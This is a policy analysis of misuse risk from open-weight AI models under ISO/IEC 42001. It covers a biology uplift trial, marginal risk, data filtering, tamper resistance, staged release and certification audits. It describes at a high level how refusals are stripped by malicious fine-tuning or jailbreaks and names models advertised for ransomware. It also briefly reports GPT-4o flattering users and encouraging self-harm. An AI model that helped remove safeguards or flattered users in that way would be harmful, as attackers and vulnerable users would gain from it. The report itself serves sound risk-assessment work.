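A biological weapon requires physical work that a model cannot do for its user, so test scores are a weaker measure of the danger than they are in hacking. The best evidence on this comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial run in a laboratory in Massachusetts.

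The trial enrolled 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that researchers often use to carry genes into cells. Together, these three tasks modelled how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet without AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' separate safety filters turned off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

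AI made no statistically significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others.

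There were signs of a smaller benefit. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI group also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a participant about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The uncertainty range runs from 0.74 times, a modest handicap, to 2.62 times, a substantial advantage. The researchers planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

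The main result is only weak evidence that AI does not help, because so few people in either group succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it, both much too high. A provider that asks a few experts to score this risk from 1 to 5 should expect their scores to be wrong too.

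The participants' comments and behaviour help to explain the result. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching somebody do it. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and the AI group's confidence in the models fell over the weeks.

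The trial ended in August 2025, and participants had access to GPT-5, its newest OpenAI model, for only the last two weeks. Open models have since overtaken most of the models they used. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, which came out four months after the trial ended. Newer models may also make fewer errors with DNA sequences, which was one of the main weaknesses in the trial, and people have had another year to learn how to use AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

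Even with better models, a real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. The trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to find without attracting attention. It also let participants work on separate tasks that an attacker would have to join together. A provider can therefore cite the trial as evidence that the uplift to novices was probably modest in mid-2025, but it would need newer evidence to say the same of a model it plans to publish now.

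### Marginal risk and the gap between open and closed models

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. To estimate it, an assessor compares the expected harm if the provider publishes the model with the expected harm if it doesn't. Suppose a new open model writes excellent scam messages, but ten equally good models are already free to download. Fraudsters may use the new model in thousands of frauds and its marginal risk may still be close to zero, because they would otherwise have used one of the other ten.

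How much GLM-5.3 added depends on what it is compared with. It added almost nothing to what AI could do, since Claude Mythos Preview was already slightly better at exploiting browsers. But criminals could not download Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3 added a lot compared with the other models that an anonymous attacker could run in private. Fasano and colleagues therefore conclude that its lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they acknowledge that defenders benefit too.

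The time open models take to catch up with closed ones roughly indicates how long such a difference lasts. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap appears longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months.

| Ability measured | Open model | Months behind closed models | Source |
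|---|---|---|---|
| General, October 2025 | Various | About 3 on average | Epoch AI |
| General, January to May 2026 | The best at each point | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| General, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 | CAISI |
| Hacking, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 | UK AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

The estimates differ partly because the testers used different models and tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed the frontier by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, on purpose or by accident, which would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

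UK AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before equally capable models become available without safeguards. It measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking for most of 2025, so defenders now seem to have less time than they did. The gap matters less for a provider deciding whether to publish, because it does not show how soon another open model would offer the same abilities. Withholding a model achieves little if a rival is about to publish an equally capable one.

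That argument is reasonable for any single release, but it can go wrong when every provider uses it. Suppose each new open model makes attackers 10% more effective than the best one before it, and each provider considers a 10% increase small enough to accept. After ten releases, attackers are about 2.6 times as effective as at the start (1.1 to the tenth power), although no provider approved a large increase. Wallace and colleagues warn of this in their own study and advise providers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of releases does not reach a dangerous level "without any clear step change".

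A provider could deal with this by measuring each release against a fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do in 2024 without AI, as well as against the latest rival model. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require this, but it does require repeated risk assessments to produce comparable results. An auditor could fairly ask how a provider can compare scores when the baseline changes each time somebody publishes a better model.

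A fixed baseline can show that open models as a whole have become dangerous without showing that one provider acting alone could reduce the danger. If nine companies publish such models and a tenth refuses, criminals lose very little, while the tenth company's honest users lose a model they could have run privately. Addressing this problem takes agreement between providers or rules that bind them all, which certifying each company separately does not provide.

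### Misuse on record in 2026

Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. Blanco credits this observation to Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and thinks it weakens the case for banning them. It is a fair point against the more alarming predictions, because if the model had made devastating attacks easy for many people, somebody would probably have noticed one.

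It is weaker evidence that nobody has used the model for crime. Z.ai can't see what people do with downloaded copies, and a company that has been hacked can rarely tell which model, if any, the attacker used. Attackers also need time to learn a new tool, and a month is a short time to do that.

There is better evidence that people are preparing to misuse open models. In GuidePoint Security's *AI export controls fail their first real test*, a consultant at the security firm said that within days of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily it could be adapted for hacking. Stokel-Walker found several altered models on Hugging Face whose creators advertised them for offensive hacking. The creators of one, a version of GLM-5.3, claim to have tested it by producing working ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Hugging Face bans models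 designed for such purposes and removed another version of GLM-5.3 in early October, but many similar models remained in November.

An altered model isn't proof of a crime. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Security firms attack their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses, and may want a model that does not refuse to help. Somebody who advertises a model for attacks could have those firms in mind.

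Fake sexual images are a clearer case. In June, Transformer reported that Hugging Face was hosting "nudification" tools aimed at senior American political figures, including a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet. A tool made to produce such images of a particular person has few innocent uses, and a user can harm that person with it without much technical skill.

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent to take over other people's exposed models. They used the models to steal passwords and other credentials and to mine cryptocurrency, while the owners paid the bill. This is deliberate misuse of AI, but Markovic does not identify the hijacked models as open-weight, so the case can't count as evidence about open release.

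### Can a provider still call deliberate misuse unforeseeable?

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen add that Z.ai planned to restrict the most sensitive functions to verified users, and quote an observer who believed that no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

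Other developers and governments had expected the same problem. OpenAI states in its model card for gpt-oss that a rigorous assessment of an open release should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this warning to mean that the agencies no longer think such abilities can be kept from malicious people.

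After all this, the provider of a capable open model cannot credibly call deliberate misuse unforeseeable. People have removed the refusals of thousands of models, and some advertise the results for attacks, so these forms of misuse pass even the Johner Institute's test of having happened at least once. A provider can hardly claim that help with a biological weapon never occurred to anyone when OpenAI has published a study of it. (A provider could still argue that "misuse" excludes crime, but the word "foreseeable" would no longer help it.)

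The likelihood of severe harm is a separate question. An assessor who gives "misuse" a single score will probably get it wrong, because some forms of misuse are nearly certain to happen, while nobody can estimate the likelihood of others well.

| What might happen after a capable model's weights become public | Likelihood on the evidence of late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Somebody removes its refusals | Almost certain |
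| Somebody uses it for fraud, fake sexual images or minor hacking | Very likely, though the model may add little to what other tools allow |
| It makes possible a serious cyberattack that would not otherwise have happened | Plausible for the strongest models, but no public case for GLM-5.3 by early October |
| It enables a novice to make a biological weapon | Probably low, but very uncertain, because the best trial used models from mid-2025 |

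The last of these still matters even if it scores low, because its consequences could be much worse than those of the others. The absence of past cases also can't justify a low score by itself, since a provider would be publishing a model that no attacker has had before.

Any scores a provider chooses will not stay accurate for long. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model at hacking when it came out in June 2026. UK AISI and CAISI had measured a stronger one by late July, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks after that. A provider that reviewed its risks once a year, as ISO/IEC 42001 would allow if nothing significant had changed, could have based its whole assessment on a model that was out of date within weeks.

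## What can a provider do about misuse before and after releasing weights?

A provider that expects people to misuse its model and plans to publish the weights has to take most of its measures against misuse before release, because most of the controls it has over a hosted model have no effect on downloaded copies.

ISO/IEC 42001 gives providers little specific help with misuse. Its guidance on societal impacts, B.5.5, recommends that an organisation analyse "how actors can misuse AI systems", and mentions deepfakes and attempts to influence elections. This is the closest the standard comes to describing deliberate misuse, and it supports the wide reading of clause 6.1.4, although guidance can't settle what a requirement means. The AI security threats that Annex B names are data poisoning (slipping bad examples into the training data), model stealing and model inversion (working out private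 training data from a model's answers). The list is open-ended, but it leaves out jailbreaking and malicious fine-tuning, and model stealing is irrelevant once a provider has published the weights.

### Controls on a hosted model and on a downloaded copy

Refusal training is the main safeguard that remains in a model after its weights are released. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it refuses similar ones. This fits control A.6.1.2, under which an organisation sets objectives for responsible development and builds in measures to achieve them. A criminal who uses a hosted model has to find a jailbreak, and the provider can retrain the model in response. If he has the weights, he can remove the refusals himself by fine-tuning the model. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks of this kind, a few harmful examples can be enough, and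 even innocent fine-tuning, such as an accountancy firm teaching a model about tax, can weaken its safeguards.

Some providers publish filters alongside their open models, separate from the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian as examples. These filters are useful to an honest business that builds a chatbot on the model and wants to protect its customers, but a fraudster won't install them.

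Account checks establish who a customer is, perhaps before the provider unlocks its most sensitive functions. Monitoring looks for patterns that a filter would miss. For example, a friendly letter to a pensioner about her bank account looks harmless on its own, but it looks suspicious if a customer generates four thousand of them in an afternoon. ISO's guidance on monitoring, B.6.2.6, is mostly about errors and performance, but it also recommends considering whether a use is appropriate when people use a system for something it wasn't designed for. A provider that hosts the model can ban a customer whose use is inappropriate, but it can't check, monitor or ban people who run private copies.

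Hosted providers can also patch a model or withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with its open model, gpt-oss. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems*. ISO's guidance on technical documentation suggests a plan for rolling back a system or turning off features, and NIST matches its item on phasing out AI systems safely to B.6.2.6. For an open model, such a plan can cover the provider's website and the model's next version, but not the copies people already have.

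Documentation, incident reports and contracts remain more effective after release than controls that require the provider to run the model. ISO's guidance on customers, B.10.4, gives the example of a provider that treats a risk by telling its customer about it, so the customer can act. This could work well for a bank that builds a chatbot on an open model. It doesn't stop a fraudster, and a very detailed warning might give him ideas. Incident reports also become less useful after release. If a pensioner reports a scam that came from a hosted model, the provider may be able to find the conversation and close the account. The provider can't find out who wrote the message if it came from a downloaded copy, though it can still improve its next model or warn the public.

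The Annex A controls in the table are the closest matches, since the annex does not name most of these measures.

| Measure | Closest Annex A controls | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | A.6.1.2, A.6.2.4 | Works until someone finds a jailbreak | Anyone can remove it by fine-tuning |
| Input and output filters | A.6.1.2, A.6.2.6 | Provider runs and updates them | Optional |
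| Account checks | A.9.4, if it covers customers | Provider can require them | None |
| Monitoring | A.6.2.6, A.6.2.8 | Provider can examine all requests | None by the provider |
| Bans | A.9.4, if it covers customers | Effective until the person opens another account | None |
| Patches | A.6.2.6 | Reach every user | Reach only those who choose to update |
| Withdrawal | A.6.2.6, A.6.2.7 | Ends access | Stops new downloads from the provider only |
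| User documentation | A.6.2.7, A.8.2 | Helps honest users | Helps honest users |
| Incident reporting | A.8.3, A.8.4 | Can lead to a ban or a fix | Can lead to a warning or a better next model |
| Contract terms | A.10.2, A.10.4 | Provider can enforce them by cutting off access | Useful mainly against businesses it can identify |

### Testing the weights as an attacker would

A provider that plans to publish only the weights should test them without its filters. ISO/IEC 42001 comes close to recommending this. Its testing guidance (B.6.2.4) covers a system's components as well as the whole system, and its deployment guidance (B.6.2.5) recommends considering whether the organisation will deploy components, such as software and models, separately.

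An attacker can change the model's weights as well as remove its filters, so the tester has to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes and measure what the altered version can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Safety tests often cover only the original model, and *TamperBench* warns that this can make the model's safeguards look more durable than they are.

Besides fine-tuning a model, people can tamper with it by merging it with other models, deleting parts of it, or storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines. Each of these can damage safeguards. *Open Technical Problems* notes that a defence may survive one kind of tampering and fail against another, and that there is no standard set of attacks for testing. A provider can therefore show through testing that a model is dangerous more easily than that it is safe, since somebody may later find a better attack.

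Few developers report tampering tests. *Open Technical Problems* reviewed the documentation of ten of the most popular open model families released between January and October 2025. Six described some selection of training data for safety, but only gpt-oss came with tampering tests. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Developers may have taken precautions they didn't disclose, but outsiders can't give them credit for those.

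### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous information. With data filtering, the developer tries to keep the model from learning that information by removing certain documents before training, so that an attacker who strips out the refusals can extract little of it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran a large public test of this idea. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from the unfiltered collection. For the others, software searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology and flagged those that contained at least two. The strong filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main collection. The weak filter removed fewer documents in the last part of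 training, where a small model rechecked the flagged documents and restored about half. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used a multiple-choice test on harmless topics close to those a weapon-maker would need. Always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46% on the original test, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the researchers removed the questions that models could answer without reading them. In a harder version, where the models couldn't compare the answers side by side, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They showed no loss of general ability.

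Then the researchers attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on scientific text about dangerous biology, for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after initial training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid a leading rival defence, but the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the same treatment.

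The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think collecting good training material would be harder. The biology collection they used is part of a set of research data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, and a real weapon-maker would need more dangerous and specialised material. That would deter many people, but if one person published such a collection, everyone else could use it.

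A larger weakness is that a model can use information it never learned in training if someone supplies it. When the researchers gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, they could answer questions about it. Adding a defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety methods, raises the same problem with models that search the internet. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a person can find the document, the model may add little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so when a novice needs twenty papers explained and connected.

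The experiment also used small models that weren't trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. It tested knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a project. *Open Technical Problems* reports that Wallace and colleagues found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

### Later work and the limits of filtering

Some of the best later evidence comes from Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so they could keep the harmless parts of a text. As a test, they tried to remove medical knowledge. Filtering tokens reduced it as much as filtering documents did, with less damage to other abilities. The method worked better on larger models, and for the largest it made learning about medicine 7,000 times less compute-efficient. This eases the worry that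 filtering would work only on small models like those in *Deep Ignorance*.

Medicine was a convenient stand-in, but it also shows how filtering can make a model less useful. A model without medical knowledge couldn't help a father work out how much of a drug to give his daughter. Developers would presumably filter out something narrower, such as methods for making viruses more infectious, but vaccine researchers need some of that knowledge too.

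Filtering seems to work best on specialised knowledge that appears in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it is much less useful against general tendencies, such as a willingness to insult people or comply with harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems* leaves open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Filtering can hardly prevent fraud, because the ability to write a polite letter from a bank is also enough to write a fake one.

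A provider can also truthfully report that it filters its training data even if it has removed nothing about weapons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, names personal data and sexual or other "not safe for work" content as its filter categories and leaves detection of individual harms to future work. Controls A.7.3 and A.7.6 call for an organisation to document how it selects and prepares data, so an auditor could ask a provider what its filter was for and how much it removed.

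### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer that has already trained a model on dangerous material can try to make that knowledge hard to recover. One method is to simulate an attacker. The developer fine-tunes the model for harmful purposes, checks what knowledge this recovers, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack will recover less. It repeats this many times, while also training on ordinary tasks to keep the model useful.

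Such defences have been disappointing. Their developers often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but *Open Technical Problems* finds that the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. The stronger defences also tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency. The defences fail partly because each developer trains against a few attacks, and a real attacker can try another.

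*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) pursues stronger simulated attacks, while *A Few Steps Further* (2026) addresses why defences weaken as an attacker keeps training. For now, a provider could reasonably assume that tamper resistance makes attacks harder, but not that it makes a dangerous model safe to publish.

### Releasing in stages, or not at all

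A provider can move from a closed model to a public download in stages. It can begin with a small group of testers, then offer a hosted service, then let customers fine-tune the model on the provider's machines, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming has happened. At each stage before publication, it learns how people use the model and can still stop the release.

The fine-tuning stage is especially informative. A provider would normally block customers from training on harmful examples, but *Open Technical Problems* points out that a provider preparing for an open release may prefer to allow this, so that it can observe realistic misuse while it still controls the model. It would have to keep the altered versions on its own machines and monitor them closely. Staging can still miss criminals who wait until the weights are public before misusing the model.

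Some technical measures fall between releasing the weights openly and keeping them private. A provider can publish part of a model and keep the rest on its servers, so that nobody can run the whole model alone. This slows the model down, and attackers can often reconstruct a small missing part. The provider can also tie a model to particular secure chips, but many users won't have them. Or it can publish the model in encrypted form, but current methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than the 6.9 billion in *Deep Ignorance*.

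Withholding the weights is the most reliable way to keep people from altering them, but people could still misuse the hosted service or steal the weights. It also deprives honest users of the benefits of an open release. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a staged release fits most easily into the deployment plan that A.6.2.5 calls for. The provider could make each stage conditional on the results of the previous one.

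### What remains possible after release

A provider can still look for altered copies of its model that have been posted publicly. Some developers plant a watermark, a distinctive behaviour or a pattern in the weights that identifies a model. Statistical tests can also show whether two models came from separate training runs. A provider could use this evidence to ask a website to remove a version altered for attacks.

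Neither method can reliably track every copy. According to *Open Technical Problems*, common changes such as fine-tuning and merging can make current watermarks undetectable, and mapping the relationships between all the models on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Even a perfect watermark would not reveal a copy on a fraudster's own computer. A provider can use what it learns from these methods mainly in its next risk assessment and its next model.

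### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people a year try to get help with a crime from a provider's hosted model. Refusals and filters stop 95% of them, which leaves 50. Monitoring stops half of those before they get what they want, so 25 succeed.

The provider then publishes the weights, and the same 1,000 people switch to a copy that doesn't refuse requests. The safeguards and monitoring don't apply to that copy, so all 1,000 get help, 40 times as many as before.

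| | Hosted model | Stripped open copy |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious attempts a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped by refusals and filters | 950 | 0 |
| Stopped by monitoring | 25 | 0 |
| Attempts that get help | 25 | 1,000 |

These figures measure assistance rather than harm, since many of the 1,000 would give up, get caught, or commit the same crime without the model. The figures also leave out the benefits of openness.

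The result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone switches. If only 100 people did, about 122 would get help, including 22 of the 900 who stayed with the hosted model. That is still almost five times the original figure. Data filtering might reduce the total a little. If all 1,000 switched but 40 of them wanted help with dangerous biology, which the model had never learned, perhaps 960 would get help. The marginal risk would be much smaller if an equally good open model were already available.

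The provider would record its safeguards and monitoring as treatments for misuse of the hosted service, with 25 assisted attempts a year as the residual risk. The published weights would need their own entry. ISO allows an organisation to justify excluding controls for specific AI systems, so the statement of applicability could include monitoring for the hosted service and explain why it is impossible for downloaded copies. The treatment plan for the weights would list what the provider did before release, such as data filtering and adversarial fine-tuning tests, and give a separate estimate of residual risk. Managers' acceptance of 25 assisted attempts for the hosted service would not cover 1,000 for the weights.

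If the provider's own risk criteria allow no more than 50 assisted attempts a year, the hosted service meets the limit but the open release does not. The provider could keep the weights private, find better safeguards, or raise the limit. Clause 6.1.3 would let managers approve a higher residual risk, but an auditor would have good reason to question an increase from 50 to 1,000 made the week before a launch.

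### A decision that nobody can reverse

ISO/IEC 42001 has no special step for irreversible decisions. A provider follows the same process to publish a model's weights as for any other significant change, and the standard does not require a waiting period, outside review or approval from more senior management.

Open-weight release fits poorly with ISO/IEC 42001's Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, which relies on an organisation being able to act on what it discovers. If a risk treatment fails on a hosted model, the provider might have a better filter in place by the end of the week. Once the weights are published, the provider can still update its plan but can't apply the changes to copies on other people's computers. The assessment before release therefore matters far more than any that come after it.

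Publishing the weights removes the controls that the earlier estimate depended on, as the jump from 25 to 1,000 illustrates. Publication therefore counts as a significant change that calls for a new assessment, even if the provider reviewed the hosted model a month earlier.

Because a provider can't undo the release of weights, it also has reason to want stronger evidence beforehand. If it waits, it can still publish later. If a test due in six weeks might show that the model helps novices make a weapon, it is probably worth waiting for the result. This doesn't justify waiting forever, since there will always be another test, and honest users lose something in the meantime.

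A provider can fill the gap by adding its own controls. Before any open release, it could require tests of the weights without filters, an attempt by outsiders to fine-tune the model for harm, and approval from the chief executive. ISO's guidance on deployment already suggests release criteria and management sign-offs. Once the provider put these requirements in its treatment plan, it would have to follow them.

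## Could a provider that ignores weapons uplift be certified?

An auditor can check whether a provider followed its own plan for preventing misuse, but has much less power to object that the plan was too weak. A provider could therefore publish a model that gives novices real help with a biological weapon and still hold a certificate. Whether it would get one depends on which models it submits for audit, what it has written down, and how the auditor reads clause 6.1.4.

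### What an auditor examines

Audits under ISO/IEC 42001 follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard that sets the general rules for certifying management systems. The provider and the certification body first agree on the scope. If the provider leaves out its open-weight models, the auditor has no reason to ask how it assessed them.

The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the main documents and judges whether the organisation is ready. SIS Certifications' *Documentation required for ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certifications* (2024), one certifier's checklist, begins with a manual, the organisation's role, its internal and external issues, its interested parties and their needs, the scope, and a statement of commitment from top management.

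In stage 2, the auditor checks whether people do what the documents describe. She interviews staff, watches them work and samples their records. For an open-weight model, she might choose one release and follow it through the impact assessment, the risk score, the treatment plan, the results of any tests in the plan, and the manager's dated approval. She would also compare the controls in use with the statement of applicability, and look for the internal audits and management reviews that the standard requires.

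The auditor can miss omissions because she checks only a sample. Suppose a provider has released 40 models, and she checks the assessments for four of them, picked at random. If only one of the 40 assessments leaves out misuse, she has a 10% chance of seeing it. If all 40 leave it out, she will find the problem in any sample.

When the auditor finds that the organisation has not met a requirement, she records a nonconformity. She has to name the requirement and describe her evidence, so she can't record one just because she thinks a decision was reckless. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and the organisation must correct it before getting a certificate. For a minor one, the organisation needs only a correction plan that the certifier accepts. The auditor may also note an opportunity for improvement, which the organisation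 can ignore.

This process does not require anyone to test the model. The auditor asks whether the provider ran the tests it planned and what it did with the results, but she would not normally fine-tune the model to see what it could do without its refusals. A provider may not need a finished model. The AIQI Consortium, an industry group, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* that a new organisation might be able to get certified before its business is fully operational, if it can show that its policies, procedures and governance are in place.

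### What ISO/IEC 42006 expects of auditors

ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, contains the first international rules written specifically for auditors of AI management systems. It came out in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. Before that, auditors worked from a draft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How ISO 42001 Strengthens AI Cybersecurity and Data Privacy*. Mark Thirlwell of the British Standards Institution (BSI) told the magazine that the market for AI audits was in danger of becoming "the wild west". BSI sells these audits, so it has a commercial interest in rules that keep out less careful competitors, but the concern is reasonable.

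Under ISO/IEC 42006, an auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. She also needs 24 hours of training in this kind of audit, and recent experience of auditing other management systems. The leader of the team must have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because few people had done so in 2025, ISO/IEC allows three audits of information security systems to count instead for up to two years after the year of publication.

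The audit team as a whole must know how organisations assess AI risks and impacts and understand every control in Annex A. ISO/IEC lists several documents the team should know in particular, including ISO/IEC 42005, the guide to impact assessments, which has a subsection on reasonably foreseeable misuse. Auditors should therefore know that an assessment has to deal with misuse in some form. But the guide could also lead them to the narrow reading, because its final draft limits such misuse to the behaviour of intended users.

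The competence requirements don't mention misuse, jailbreaking, fine-tuning or weapons, and they don't require auditors to know how to measure what a model can do. The closest requirement is that the team can trace signs of "incidents with serious negative effects on affected persons" back to the relevant part of the management system. If criminals had used a provider's model to defraud thousands of pensioners, this skill would help the team find the assessment that had missed the danger. It is less useful for a weapon that nobody has built yet, because there is no incident to trace.

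A certifier has to define what its audit team must know about the technical areas in the scope. It can describe those areas by field, such as language processing, or by application, such as healthcare. When it audits the maker of a general-purpose model, it could choose to require a biologist on the team, and the AIQI Consortium notes that technical experts may support auditors. But a certifier that sent only specialists in language processing would have a good argument that it had followed the rules.

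ISO/IEC 42006 also limits what auditors can do about a weakness they notice. Certifiers may not consult for their clients or recommend specific solutions. An auditor who thinks a provider's tests for weapons uplift are poor can record a nonconformity or note room for improvement, but can't tell the provider which test to run.

Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold any relevant records because they are confidential or sensitive. If the certifier decides it can't audit the system properly without them, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access. This could easily happen with records of weapons testing, because a detailed account of how a model helped a tester with a pathogen might itself be dangerous. The certifier could accept a summary, but it would then know less about the most serious risk than about ordinary ones.

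### Three providers of the same model

Suppose three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each publish the weights of the same model. Once someone removes its refusals, the model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. All three include the model in the scope of their certification, and no law or contract adds to their duties.

| Provider | What its records contain | Best clause for a nonconformity | Strength of the auditor's case |
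|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | An impact assessment that covers only intended use | 6.1.4 | Very strong |
| Birch | An assessment of careless use, with a note that crime is not foreseeable misuse | 6.1.4 | Reasonable but open to dispute |
| Cedar | An assessment that finds a serious weapons risk, and managers' acceptance of it | 6.1.2, if the scoring is unsound | Weak, unless Cedar broke its own rules |

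Alder has no good defence, because it skipped a step that clause 6.1.4 requires. It can't rely on the narrow reading, under which "foreseeable misuse" excludes crime, because it hasn't assessed careless misuse either. If Alder's managers say they discussed the subject at a meeting, the auditor can ask for the record. She would probably call the nonconformity major if Alder never assesses misuse for any model, and minor if one team forgot a step that the others follow.

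Alder could fix the problem without thinking about weapons. It could write a few pages about doctors who trust wrong answers and students who ignore warnings, add them to its assessment, and declare the nonconformity closed. It would then be in the same position as Birch.

Birch has assessed misuse, documented the result and explained why it left out criminals. The auditor has the better reading of the clause, but Birch can cite the documents that support the narrow reading. It could also appeal to the certification body, whose decision would settle only that dispute. Some auditors would record a minor nonconformity, while others would note an opportunity for improvement, in which case Birch would get its certificate without changing anything.

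The auditor may do better to avoid arguing about the word "misuse", because the same clause covers the consequences of deployment, which could include a weapon made with the help of these weights. She can also check Birch's records for contradictions. If Birch adopted an objective of not helping people commit violence, banned weapons in its use policy, or trained the model to refuse questions about them, she can ask why it took precautions against something it considered outside its concern. None of these facts would prove a breach, but together they would make the omission much harder to defend.

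Cedar is the hardest of the three to fault, although it knows the most about the danger. Suppose it scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiplies the two scores, and accepts any risk of 12 or less. It rates a biological attack as unlikely (2) and most serious (5), for a score of 10. Its managers sign the assessment and publish the weights. Cedar has done what clause 6.1.4 requires, and clause 6.1.3 sets no limit on the residual risk that managers may accept.

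The auditor can still examine how Cedar got its numbers. If the likelihood score of 2 came from tests of the published model with its refusals in place, she could argue that the score isn't a valid result under clause 6.1.2, because anyone can alter the weights. If the person who chose the score knows nothing about biology, she may be able to use clause 7.2, which requires an organisation to make sure that people whose work affects its AI performance are competent. If Cedar accepts every score up to 25, the highest possible, its criteria fail the requirement in clause 6.1.1 that they help to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks.

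A careful company could avoid all these mistakes. If Cedar hired qualified biologists, tested the altered model, set its criteria long before the release and applied them consistently, the auditor would struggle to name a requirement that Cedar had broken, even if she thought that accepting a 10 was appalling.

This gives providers a poor incentive, because Cedar investigated thoroughly and has a damaging finding to explain, while Birch has none. No clause expressly requires Birch to measure uplift. However, Cedar's records name the managers who accepted the risk, and some managers would refuse to sign such a document. Having to sign may prevent some bad releases, but this depends on the managers' fear of blame rather than on the auditor.

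### IBM's certificate for Granite

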